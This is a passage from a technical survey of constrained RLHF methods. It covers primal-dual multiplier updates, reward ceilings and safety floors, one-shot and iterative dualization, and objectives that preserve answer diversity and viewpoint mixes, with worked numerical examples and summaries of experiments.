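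With fixed multipliers, training the policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward r₀ + Σ μᵢrᵢ. The difficulty is finding multipliers for which this problem has the same solution as the constrained one. Such multipliers exist if the policy can be any probability distribution, the objective includes a KL penalty, and at least one policy exceeds every floor. This property, called strong duality, can fail when the policy has to be a neural network of a given size.

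### Alternating updates and why they oscillate

The standard method, primal-dual training, adjusts the policy and the multipliers together. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Score them with every reward model.
3. Update the policy, usually with PPO, to raise r₀ + Σ μᵢrᵢ.
4. Update each multiplier: μᵢ ← max(0, μᵢ − η(vᵢ − θᵢ)), where η is a step size.

If the floor is 0.6, the average score is 0.5 and η is 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β in much the same way to move the divergence towards a target, with β as the multiplier.

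The multiplier rises while the score is below the floor, so it peaks just as the score reaches the floor. The policy then overshoots. The multiplier starts to fall, but it stays too high for a while and later drops too low, and the cycle repeats.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a class of simple games. In the smallest, one player chooses x to maximise xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players move at the same time with step size α, the updates are x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx. Each round multiplies x² + y² by 1 + α², so the players spiral away from the solution. At α = 0.1, their distance from it doubles about every 139 rounds.

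For problems of this kind, the theory guarantees only that the average of all the points visited approaches the solution, given suitable step sizes. Developers deploy the last policy rather than an average of hundreds, so this guarantee is of little help to them. A KL penalty damps the rotation by pulling the policy towards one particular distribution, but it can prevent oscillation only if the steps are small enough.

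### Ceilings on rewards that stop tracking quality

To set a ceiling, a developer must first find the score at which further increases start to reduce quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this score the "proxy point" in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They studied a case with two rewards, in which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, read part of a conversation between people from the DailyDialog dataset and wrote the next reply.

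One reward was METEOR, which compares the words and phrasing of the model's reply with those of the person's actual reply. The other was an intent reward, which is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as question or information, and 0 otherwise. The "true" score combined other automatic metrics.

Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on each reward alone, with no KL penalty. In both cases the true score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface that predicts the true score from both rewards, and it peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. These values differed from the peaks for each reward separately, because the two rewards are correlated and training on one also changes the other.

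With these thresholds they compared five methods:

| Method | Objective | Limit on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | maximise a fixed weighted sum of the rewards | none |
| PPO-SAT | bring each reward as near as possible to its threshold | none |
| All-PPO | maximise a fixed weighted sum of the rewards | at most the threshold |
| μ-PPO | stay close to the starting model | at least the threshold |
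| ξ-PPO | stay close to the starting model | equal to the threshold |

The limits in μ-PPO are floors, but they can work like ceilings. Raising a reward normally increases the KL divergence from the starting model, so minimising that divergence discourages scores above the threshold. In ξ-PPO the multipliers can also be negative, which lets training push a score back down.

Over five random seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best true scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its threshold, which may explain the difference. All-PPO kept both rewards below their ceilings but did worse. Its objective pushes each score up while its constraint pushes it down, and in at least one run the multipliers swung widely. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that such swings are worst when a threshold is in the middle of a reward's range, and that averaging over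 runs can hide them.

The comparison was fair to PPO, since the researchers spent ten runs tuning its weights, as many as they spent finding the thresholds. But those weights suited one length of training, and when training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO.

Moving the thresholds by 10% in either direction made ξ-PPO worse. With lower thresholds, the true score rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. With higher thresholds, training put too little weight on the KL term and pushed the rewards beyond the point where they were useful. Thresholds taken from the joint surface also worked better than those taken from each reward alone.

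#### Searching for thresholds within one run

Finding the thresholds took ten runs of 128,000 steps, followed by a final run to train the policy. To save computation, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps. They used the Nelder-Mead method, which needs no gradients. With two rewards, it keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each pair, and the researchers measure the true score at each one. The method then replaces the worst pair, usually with one on the opposite side of the other two, and repeats.

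The search reached a strong true score with far less computation, but it needed a good starting point. The researchers began close to the starting model's own scores because the method otherwise proposed threshold pairs that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They also limited each pair to at most an eighth of the run. Only a small range of pairs was feasible, so the first candidates may already have included a decent one. The researchers say the method still needs tests with more than two rewards.

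#### What the true score measured

Every version of the method needs some access to the true score, which in practice means pausing training to ask people. This study instead computed the true score automatically, half from lexical similarity to the reference reply and half from diversity measures such as vocabulary size. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these metrics so that the true score would rise and then fall as each reward increased, not to represent human preferences. The experiment can therefore show that constraints help once a reward has a known peak, but not how often learned reward models have one.

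The theory also suggests that, with only one reward, a score threshold is just another way of choosing β. Among all policies with a given expected reward, the one closest to the reference policy is proportional to π_ref exp(μr), which is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/μ. In the earlier three-response example, a target score of 1.17 gives β ≈ 0.1 and the same probabilities as before. A threshold is useful if the developer knows which score is safe but not which β or KL budget is. With several rewards, the multipliers also set the rewards' relative weights, which a KL budget cannot do.

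#### A retest with a learned reward model

Dai and colleagues included ξ-PPO among the baselines in their gold-model experiments on supported responses, where the proxy reward was a learned model. To set the threshold, they repeatedly measured where the gold score peaked and used the most cautious value.

The constraint held the proxy score near the threshold, as intended, but the gold score kept changing. Training was unstable, and response lengths varied more unpredictably than with any other method tested.

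Quality can change while the proxy score stays steady, because many policies can have the same average score. If a reward model favours long answers, a good short answer and a padded poor one may score the same. In theory, only one of the policies at the threshold is closest to the starting model, and its gold score is fixed. The drift suggests that training had not settled on that policy.

The retest was only a partial replication because it used a single reward model and so could not test how ξ-PPO balances several rewards, one of the method's main purposes. Dai and colleagues also changed how the method bounds the multiplier, because the original version reacted too slowly for their short runs. Their results still weaken the case for relying on a ceiling alone when the reward is a learned model.

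### A floor on safety

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the same mathematics to a floor. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, since a model can avoid harm by refusing to answer. The researchers collected separate comparisons for the two qualities and trained a reward model r on helpfulness and a cost model c on harmfulness. They then maximised the expected reward subject to a limit on the expected cost:

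maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

This is a floor on safety if a response's safety score is −c. Training used PPO with an adjustable multiplier and a KL term, and ran for three rounds. From the second round on, people also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

A threshold only has meaning if the score has a fixed zero. Comparisons alone leave the zero arbitrary, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains how a cost model can fix the zero. Besides comparing responses, labellers mark each one as safe or unsafe, and training treats the mark as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary, where the cost is zero. A response then counts as safe if its cost is zero or less.

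*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset for this kind of training, reports that the method lowered the cost scores of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to hostile prompts. A fixed cost model assigned these scores, so the result doesn't show that people would have found the answers safer.

The constraint also applies only to the average cost. If half the responses have a cost of −5 and half have a cost of +5, the average is zero and the policy meets a limit of d = 0, although half its responses are unsafe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

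A model can also miss its limit by chance, because training estimates the average from a sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the original method gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. The paper replaces the limit on the estimated average with one that must hold with high probability.

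### Finding the multiplier before training

Primal-dual training changes the objective while the policy is still learning it. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by calculating the multiplier in advance. The method keeps the usual KL penalty and requires the average safety score g to exceed the reference policy's average by a margin b. Because the constraint compares two averages on the same prompts, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect it, so the safety scores don't need a fixed zero point.

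For any multiplier μ, the best policy has the same form as the ordinary KL-penalised optimum:

π_μ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) + μ g(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

Putting this policy back into the Lagrangian gives the dual function, which depends only on μ:

D(μ) = β E_x[ log E_ref[ exp((r(x, y) + μ h(x, y))/β) ] ]

Here h is the safety score minus the required level. The inner average is over the reference policy's responses, so a developer can estimate D by sampling responses from that policy and scoring them. D is convex, and its slope is the average safety score of π_μ minus the required level. The right multiplier minimises D. It is 0 if the policy meets the floor without the safety term, and otherwise it is the value at which the policy exactly meets the floor.

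#### A worked case

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, and β = 0.5. The first response has a reward of 1 and a safety score of 0. The second has a reward of 0.5 and a safety score of 1. A policy's average safety score is then the share of the time it gives the second response.

Without a floor, the odds of the second response against the first are exp((0.5 − 1)/0.5), or about 0.37 to 1, which gives it a share of 0.27. A multiplier μ adds μ to the second response's reward, so the odds become exp(−1 + 2μ). To meet a floor of 0.6, the odds must equal 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so μ = (1 + log 1.5)/2, or about 0.70. The table repeats the calculation for other floors.

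| Floor | Multiplier | Share of second response | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 27% | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 1.97 | 95% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The multiplier is also the rate at which the penalised objective falls as the constraint tightens. At a floor of 0.6, raising it by 0.01 lowers the penalised objective by about 0.007.

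Like a KL budget, a floor still holds when the scale of the rewards changes. If both rewards doubled, the multiplier would rise to 1.20 and the second response's share would stay at 60%. With a fixed weight of 0.70 instead, the share would fall to 36%.

#### Training once

After finding μ, Huang, Li and colleagues train the policy once. In one version, they label pairs of responses with the combined score r + μg and run DPO on the labels. The other version replaces the separate reward and safety models with two policies, one trained for helpfulness and one for safety, and uses their log probability ratios to the reference policy as the scores.

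They tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that gives both harmless and unsafe answers. They used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each to estimate D. The calculation predicted the trained models' safety gains well for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, and the models came close to meeting their constraints. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the version with explicit score models was safer at any given level of helpfulness than the other methods tested, including DPO and the model released with *Safe RLHF*. The version without score models did slightly worse because the log ratios were less accurate scores.

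The number of responses per prompt matters more than the number of prompts. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable multiplier with fairly large margins. But with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the multiplier for a large margin came out too high, probably because a small sample contains few very safe responses, so the calculation needs a larger multiplier to reach the required average.

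Huang, Li and colleagues proved that errors in the score models cause at most proportional errors in the result. If the safety model's error is ε, the policy misses its safety margin by at most a multiple of ε. They measure ε on responses from the reference policy. The theorem doesn't give the size of the multiple, which can be large if the reference policy rarely produces the kinds of responses that the trained policy gives.

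### Updating the multiplier after each round of training

The formula for π_μ assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a real network trained for a few passes over the data may not reach π_μ. Suppose that in the worked case, training with μ = 0.70 raises the second response's share to only 50%. The one-shot method stops there, so the policy does not meet the floor.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, instead measure the shortfall on the trained policy, adjust the multiplier and train again. In the worked case, if each round reached the exact optimum, a multiplier starting at 0 with step size 1 would rise to 0.33, 0.51, 0.61 and 0.65. The share would rise from 27% to 42%, 51%, 55% and 58%. It would approach 60% without overshooting because the policy reaches the optimum for each multiplier before the multiplier changes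 again.

Their experiment used the same 7-billion-parameter model and score models as the one-shot study. In each round, they ran one pass of DPO over the data, then re-estimated the safety score from 600 prompts with 64 responses each. They ran the same total number of passes as the one-shot method and started the multiplier at the one-shot value.

For margins from 3 to 9, the repeated method's safety gains were closer to the targets than those of the one-shot method, which tended to fall short at small margins and overshoot at larger ones. Huang, Li and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for the one-shot method. The repeated method also gave more helpfulness at the same level of safety. The same kinds of score models guided training and measured these gains, so the experiment tests how well each method meets a numerical target more than how safe the answers are.

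A further experiment set two floors at once, on harmlessness and humour, while maximising helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues tried 14 pairs of margins with another 7-billion-parameter model, and the trained models generally met both. This table gives five of the pairs:

| Harmlessness margin | Humour margin | Gain in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | +1.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | +0.84 |
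| 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.28 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

Raising the humour margin from 0.30 to 1.20 reduced the gain in helpfulness by only 0.15. Raising the harmlessness margin reduced it much more, but the two scores have different scales, so their margins are not directly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound on how far such policies can be from the true constrained optimum. Let ν measure the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy, with ν = 0 for perfect imitation. The errors in the objective and in the constraints are at most proportional to √ν. The theorem gives the same rate for the one-shot method, with smaller constants if the multipliers are similar, so the evidence that repeated updates work better comes only from the experiments.

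### Optimistic updates

Each repeated update needs a new round of training. Li, Ju and Shroff keep the cheaper alternating method and change the update rule to stop it from oscillating. An optimistic update assumes that the latest change in the gradient will continue. If gₜ is the current gradient and gₜ₋₁ the previous one, it uses

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ = gₜ + (gₜ − gₜ₋₁)

When a score is below its floor but rising quickly, the extra term makes the multiplier rise more slowly or even fall. In the game with x and y, the term turns the outward spiral into an inward one. At α = 0.1, the distance from the solution halves about every 137 rounds instead of doubling every 139.

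Li, Ju and Shroff proved that if the policy can be any distribution, the last policy and multiplier approach the optimum, and a bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. For a neural network, they proved convergence to within some distance of the optimum. That distance depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability that the policy can give any response. In a language model this probability is tiny: a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The theorem therefore gives little idea of how close a real model will get to the optimum.

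They illustrated the method with two responses. The first has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must be at least zero, so the first response's share can be at most 0.3, which is also its share under the reference policy. With β = 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, ordinary updates kept oscillating while optimistic updates converged.

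The step sizes explain much of this difference. Near the solution, ordinary updates that change the policy and the multiplier at the same time also converge if both step sizes are below about 0.24, because the KL penalty then damps the rotation faster than the updates amplify it. Optimistic updates allow larger steps.

The same caution applies to their test on Alpaca-7B. They chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary primal-dual training unstable. At those step sizes, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and had higher final scores for both helpfulness and safety. It used the extrapolated gradient only for the multiplier and trained the policy with standard PPO, so it was simpler than the algorithm in the theorem. The experiment did not compare the methods at their respective best settings.

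### Effects on diversity

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice every time. Moskovitz and colleagues note that a constrained process may not have one. They suggest studying whether constraints could prevent collapse, but did not test the idea.

The worked case shows how a constraint can require randomness. Without the KL penalty, the best policy always gives the first response if there is no floor. A floor of 0.6 rules that policy out, and always giving the second response would give up more reward than necessary, so the best policy gives the second response exactly 60% of the time. No fixed weight can reliably produce this mixture. The policy always gives the first response if the weight is below 0.5 and always gives the second if it is above 0.5. At 0.5, every mixture is equally good.

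This randomness need not produce varied answers to each prompt, because the floor applies to an average over prompts. For example, ten equally common prompts might each have a safe and an unsafe response, with the safe one earning 0.1 units less reward on the first prompt, 0.2 less on the second, and so on up to 1.0 less on the tenth. Without a KL penalty, the policy that meets a 60% safety floor with the least loss of reward always gives the safe response on the first six prompts and never on the other four, so every prompt has a single answer. With a floor of 65%, only the seventh prompt gets a mixture.

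A floor can also reduce diversity. In the worked case, the effective number of responses (the exponential of the entropy) is 1.79 without a floor, 1.96 with a floor of 0.6, and 1.22 with a floor of 0.95. Strict safety floors could reduce diversity in practice if the safest answer to many prompts is the same refusal.

A floor on one quality does not protect variety in another. If two opposing answers to a political question are equally safe, the multiplier on a safety floor adds the same amount to both answers' rewards, which leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The majority answer then dominates as much as it would without the floor. A floor protects the minority only if its score measures what the minority wants, for example by measuring each user group's satisfaction separately.

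The experiments add little direct evidence about diversity. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO improved the true score, half of which consisted of diversity metrics, so constraints may have helped preserve varied wording. But those metrics do not show whether the model would give different replies to the same prompt. The three later studies of safety floors (Huang, Li and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; and Li, Ju and Shroff) tested how well the trained models met their targets and how helpful they remained, but not how varied their answers were.

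## Constraining the spread of answers directly

A policy can meet a minimum safety requirement and still give only one answer to each prompt. Some researchers therefore include diversity in the training objective. Their methods variously aim to match the split in raters' preferences, give all good responses equal probability, spread answers as widely as possible while keeping the reward high enough, or match a mix of viewpoints that the developer specifies.

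### Separate weights for entropy and the reference policy

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), from Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty into its two parts and gives each its own weight:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + α H(π) + β E[log π_ref(y | x)]

Here α is the weight on entropy and β is the weight on likelihood under the reference policy. Setting α = β restores the ordinary KL penalty. The optimal policy is

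π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

The ordinary optimum raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, but this one raises them to the power 1/α. Setting α = 1 leaves the odds unchanged, which gives proportional representation. The match is exact only if the reference policy assigns equal probability to the competing answers or if β = 0, but a small β causes only a small deviation. In the earlier example of apples and oranges, the optimal policy with α = 1 and β = 0.1 recommends apples 73% of the time, close to the 70% of people who prefer them.

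SPL needs no reinforcement learning. A developer can minimise a variant of DPO's loss on the comparisons:

−log σ( α log[π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

#### How SPL differs from a higher sampling temperature

Developers usually get more varied text by increasing the sampling temperature t. At each token, this raises every next-token probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. SPL's optimum is the KL-penalised optimum with the probability of each whole response raised to the power β/α and the results rescaled once, across all responses. Slocum and colleagues therefore call α/β a "global temperature".

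Sampling temperature and global temperature can give very different results. Suppose a model starts its answer with word X 70% of the time and with word Y 30% of the time. After Y it always continues the same way. After X it has a favourite continuation with probability 50% and fifty others with probability 1% each. The favourite answer starting with X therefore has probability 35%, and the answer starting with Y has probability 30%. A sampling temperature of 2 changes these to 7% and 40%, because the fifty unlikely continuations gain so much probability. A global temperature of 2 keeps the two answers in their original order and makes them nearly equally likely.

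Keeping the order does not guarantee readable text, since incoherent texts vastly outnumber coherent ones and any flattening raises their combined probability. Still, SPL produced more readable text than high-temperature sampling when Slocum and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After DPO, the model kept reusing the same name for the doctor. A sampling temperature of 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled them with non-words, while SPL at a global temperature of 2 gave similar variety with far less damage.

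They also sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature on all nine pairs. On six of them, it also beat sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens.

#### Why a middle setting worked best

Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1, because quality fell at high global temperatures. They suspect that some amplification of the majority helps by cancelling out raters' mistakes. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the majority answer when β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability.

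| Global temperature | α | 55% of raters prefer it | 80% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.1 | 88% | 99.9999% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 62% | 97% |
| 10 | 1 | 55% | 80% |

A global temperature of 2 protects narrow minorities reasonably well, but an answer that 20% of raters prefer would appear only about once in a thousand responses.

The best setting for problem-solving was lower still. The next table shows the chance that at least one attempt at a school mathematics problem from GSM8K is correct. Medium problems took another Mistral model 5 to 64 attempts to solve, and hard ones took it more than 64.

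| Method | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, 128 attempts | Medium, 1 attempt | Medium, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 85.3% |
| DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 54.1% | 6.1% | 80.2% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 58.3% | 5.8% | 81.1% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.2 | 0.9% | 43.1% | 5.2% | 74.4% |

Extra variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts, and raising the setting from 1.1 to 1.2 removed the gain. On the hard problems in MATH, a more difficult benchmark, 1.2 was the better setting (31.9% with 128 attempts, against 28.0% for DPO). When Slocum and colleagues added a cut-off for unlikely tokens to both methods, DPO did best on the hard problems in GSM8K and SPL did best on those in MATH.

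### Equal probability for every good response

SPL softens differences in reward but still favours responses that the reference policy finds likely. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, removes both influences among responses that are good enough. The developer sets a threshold τ. In each batch, the algorithm finds the responses that score at least τ and picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every response that meets the threshold with

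r(z) + β log[π_ref(z | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

Responses below τ keep their ordinary reward. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum under the new reward multiplies π_ref(y | x) by exp(r(z)/β) × π_ref(z | x)/π_ref(y | x). The factor π_ref(y | x) cancels, so every good response gets the same probability.

In the three-response example with β = 0.1 and τ = 1.1, B is the anchor. C has a third of B's reference probability, so MARA raises its reward from 1.20 to 1.31. The optimal policy then gives B and C 44% each and A 12%. The change in reward can be tiny when β is small. If a reference policy uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, then at β = 0.001 MARA raises the rarer method's reward from 1 to 1.0027, which is enough to make the two methods equally likely under the optimal policy.

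When every response that clears the threshold gets equal probability, a view's total share depends on how many ways it can be written. A method that can be written up in ten times as many ways as its rival gets ten times the probability. The shares also don't reflect how many raters prefer each answer. If an answer that 80% of raters prefer and one that 20% prefer both clear the threshold, each gets half. Sinha and colleagues' remedy divides rewards by how often an outcome occurs, so it counts outcomes instead of texts, but someone must first decide which texts share an outcome.

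MARA also depends heavily on the reward model being accurate above the threshold. If a rare response mistakenly gets a high score, MARA makes it as likely as any good response, whereas a KL penalty gives some protection against this.

When GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to their experiment with 1s and 2s, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often and still earned nearly full reward. Their results on open-ended chat were less clear. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the others in its group, and then added MARA. The reward in the table comes from a second reward model not used in training. EAD measures variety of wording, and the last column counts responses that a classifier treats as distinct.

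| Training | Reward | EAD | Semantic diversity | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the independent reward and the variety of wording. Semantic diversity stayed at RLOO's level, below that of the untrained model. With standard errors of about 0.25, the gain in distinct responses is convincing only for the forward-KL version. The same group also added MARA to a drug-design model that proposes molecules. The model then found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules with the same number of reward calculations, though the molecules were about as structurally varied as before.

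### The most varied policy above a quality threshold

MARA applies its threshold to each response. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, set one for the average reward and look for the policy with the highest entropy that meets it:

maximise H(π) subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ R

The solution is proportional to exp(λr(x, y)), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Minimising KL(π || π_ref) under the same threshold gives the KL-penalised optimum, which differs only in that it includes π_ref as a factor. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a policy that gives every possible text equal probability.

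In the three-response example, the highest-entropy policy with the same expected reward as the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.1 still gives A 17%, but gives B and C 42% each. This raises the effective number of responses from 2.5 to 2.8 and the KL divergence from the reference policy from 0.39 to 0.51 nats.

If R is set to the expected reward of the KL-penalised optimum, that optimum also meets the threshold, so the new policy must have at least as much entropy. Pan and colleagues also define a version with an added limit on the KL divergence. By the same argument, its entropy lies between those of the other two policies.

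Without a reference policy, only the reward keeps the text coherent. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about e^1,082 different texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. At λ = 250, the value in the main experiments, good text would need a reward roughly 4 units higher than gibberish to outweigh the far greater number of gibberish texts. In practice, training starts from a competent model and stops long before it reaches the objective's optimum, so the starting model still provides some protection against incoherent text.

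#### Training on existing comparisons

The first training method puts these solutions into DPO's loss. Without a KL limit, the result is SPL's loss with α = 1/λ and β = 0. With a KL limit, it is SPL's loss with α = (1 + λ₂)/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁, where λ₁ is the multiplier for reward and λ₂ the multiplier for divergence. The weights Pan and colleagues use correspond to α = 0.004 and β = 0 without the limit, and to α = 0.014 and β = 0.01 with it. Because the losses are identical in form, any difference in results from SPL must come from the weights or from chance. Pan and colleagues, however, present their objective as distinct from SPL and attribute SPL's uneven results to the lack of a joint constraint.

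The weights are also fixed in advance. Training never compares the expected reward with R or adjusts λ to meet it, so in the terms used earlier, this is a penalty rather than a constraint.

Pan and colleagues tested four small models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. The table shows results for two of the models. Diversity is the average of scores for variety in wording, meaning and grammar over 16 responses, and GPT-4o rated quality out of ten.

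| Training | Qwen 7B, diversity | Qwen 7B, quality | Llama 8B, diversity | Llama 8B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.3 | 7.78 | 39.5 | 7.67 |
| KL penalty | 37.0 | 7.90 | 38.0 | 7.80 |
| SPL | 40.8 | 7.82 | 37.2 | 6.71 |
| maximum entropy | 38.7 | 7.92 | 39.2 | 7.84 |
| maximum entropy with KL limit | 38.3 | 7.96 | 39.7 | 7.31 |

The maximum-entropy version without a KL limit produced more varied answers than the KL-penalised baseline on all four models, without reducing quality. SPL gave the most variety on Qwen 7B but did badly on Llama 8B. Since the methods share a loss, these results suggest that good weights depend on the model, which is a problem for developers who don't have the resources to search for them.

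#### Training on fresh samples

The second method trains the model on its own answers to mathematics problems. When an answer was wrong and received no reward, the entropy term still let the policy lower its loss by becoming more random, so entropy soared and the reward collapsed. Pan and colleagues fixed this by applying the entropy term only to correct outputs. Pass@1 then stayed close to that of the KL-penalised baseline, and pass@k was higher at large k, especially on harder problems.

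### Holding viewpoints near a chosen mix

Entropy counts two paraphrases as two different responses, so a policy can be highly varied in this sense and still argue only one side. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, constrain the viewpoints themselves. Each response y to a prompt expresses one viewpoint s, and p(s) is the share of the policy's responses that express it. The developer chooses a target mix q(s) and a tolerance ε. The problem is to

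maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref) subject to KL(p || q) ≤ ε

#### Why the best answers within each viewpoint stay the same

Let π* be the ordinary KL-penalised optimum and p* its mix of viewpoints. As shown earlier, the penalised objective equals a constant minus β KL(π || π*), so the task is to find the policy closest to π* that meets the constraint. Any policy first chooses a viewpoint and then a response that expresses it, π(y) = p(s)π(y | s), and the divergence splits in the same way:

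KL(π || π*) = KL(p || p*) + Σₛ p(s) KL(π(· | s) || π*(· | s))

The constraint concerns only p. Nothing therefore stops the policy from copying π* within each viewpoint, which reduces the second term to zero. This gives

π(y) = π*(y) × p(s)/p*(s)

All responses with the same viewpoint are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. The remaining step is to choose p. If μ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the best mix minimises β KL(p || p*) + μ KL(p || q), and the solution is

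p(s) ∝ p*(s)^(β/(β + μ)) × q(s)^(μ/(β + μ))

The resulting mix of answers, p, is a compromise between p*, the mix that reward optimisation alone would produce, and the target, q. It equals q when the tolerance is zero, and p* when p* already meets the constraint.

In the three-response example, suppose A expresses one viewpoint, B and C express the other, and the target is an even split. The last row of the table shows the result with zero tolerance.

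| Method | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 17% | 62% | 21% | 1.17 |
| SPL, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 25% | 48% | 28% | 1.15 |
| MARA, β = 0.1, τ = 1.1 | 12% | 44% | 44% | 1.18 |
| maximum entropy, R = 1.17 | 17% | 42% | 42% | 1.17 |
| viewpoint target | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 1.10 |

B is still three times as likely as C, and A has half the probability despite its lower reward. MARA and maximum entropy even out B and C but leave A's viewpoint rare.

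If a developer fixes μ instead of ε, the policy can fall short of the target, but lowering β no longer eliminates the minority answer. In the usual case of 80% support for one answer, with equal reference probabilities, a target of 80/20 and μ = 1, the minority answer gets 7.4% of responses when β = 0.1 and 6.0% when β = 0.01. Its share never drops below 5.9%, however small β is.

#### From the theory to a training method

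Estimating p separately for every prompt would take many samples. The practical version, stance-distribution matching, pools the responses to all prompts that raise the same issue. One language-model judge scores each prompt from 0 to 3 for relevance to the issue, and prompts that score at least 2 count. Another judge places each response on a seven-point scale between two opposing views or marks it as malformed. The software keeps a running estimate p̂ of the mix over roughly the last 256 ratings and adds

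μ[log q(s) − log p̂(s)]

to the response's reward. If a stance should make up 25% of responses but currently makes up 5%, a response that takes it earns a bonus of 1.6μ. Malformed responses get a fixed penalty that is worse than any misplaced stance.

Pooling answers across prompts weakens the constraint, because a policy could always favour hierarchy in questions about work, always oppose it in questions about family, and still match an even target. Dierking and colleagues argue that the mix across prompts is what matters once a model is in use. However, the method can succeed without any diversity in the answers to each prompt, so everyone who asks a particular question may get the same side.

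#### The experiment

Dierking and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on open-ended questions about everyday decisions. In each of two runs, a reward model favoured one side of one cultural value, and a target applied to a different value. Both targets were symmetrical and gave no weight to the neutral midpoint. Training used μ = 1 and β = 0.01.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
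| Rewarded value | masculinity | indulgence |
| Share of default answers on the rewarded side | 43% → 97% | 82% → 91% |
| Value with a target | power distance | individualism |
| KL divergence from the target (nats) | 0.58 → 0.24 | 1.12 → 0.67 |

Answers on the rewarded value collapsed onto one side as usual, while the mix of answers on the other value moved closer to its target in both runs. In the first run, a model that had mostly rejected hierarchy came to argue for both sides. In the second, most of the gain came from a drop in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%. This was partly because many questions about individualism also involved indulgence, and the reward kept pushing those answers toward one side.

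These runs show that the two goals can coexist, but neither reached its target. The same judge model also supplied the training signal and measured the result. The theorem about answers within each viewpoint does not cover the pooled training method. Other experiments in the paper found that one-sided training makes models harder to steer, but Dierking and colleagues did not test whether a viewpoint target prevents this.

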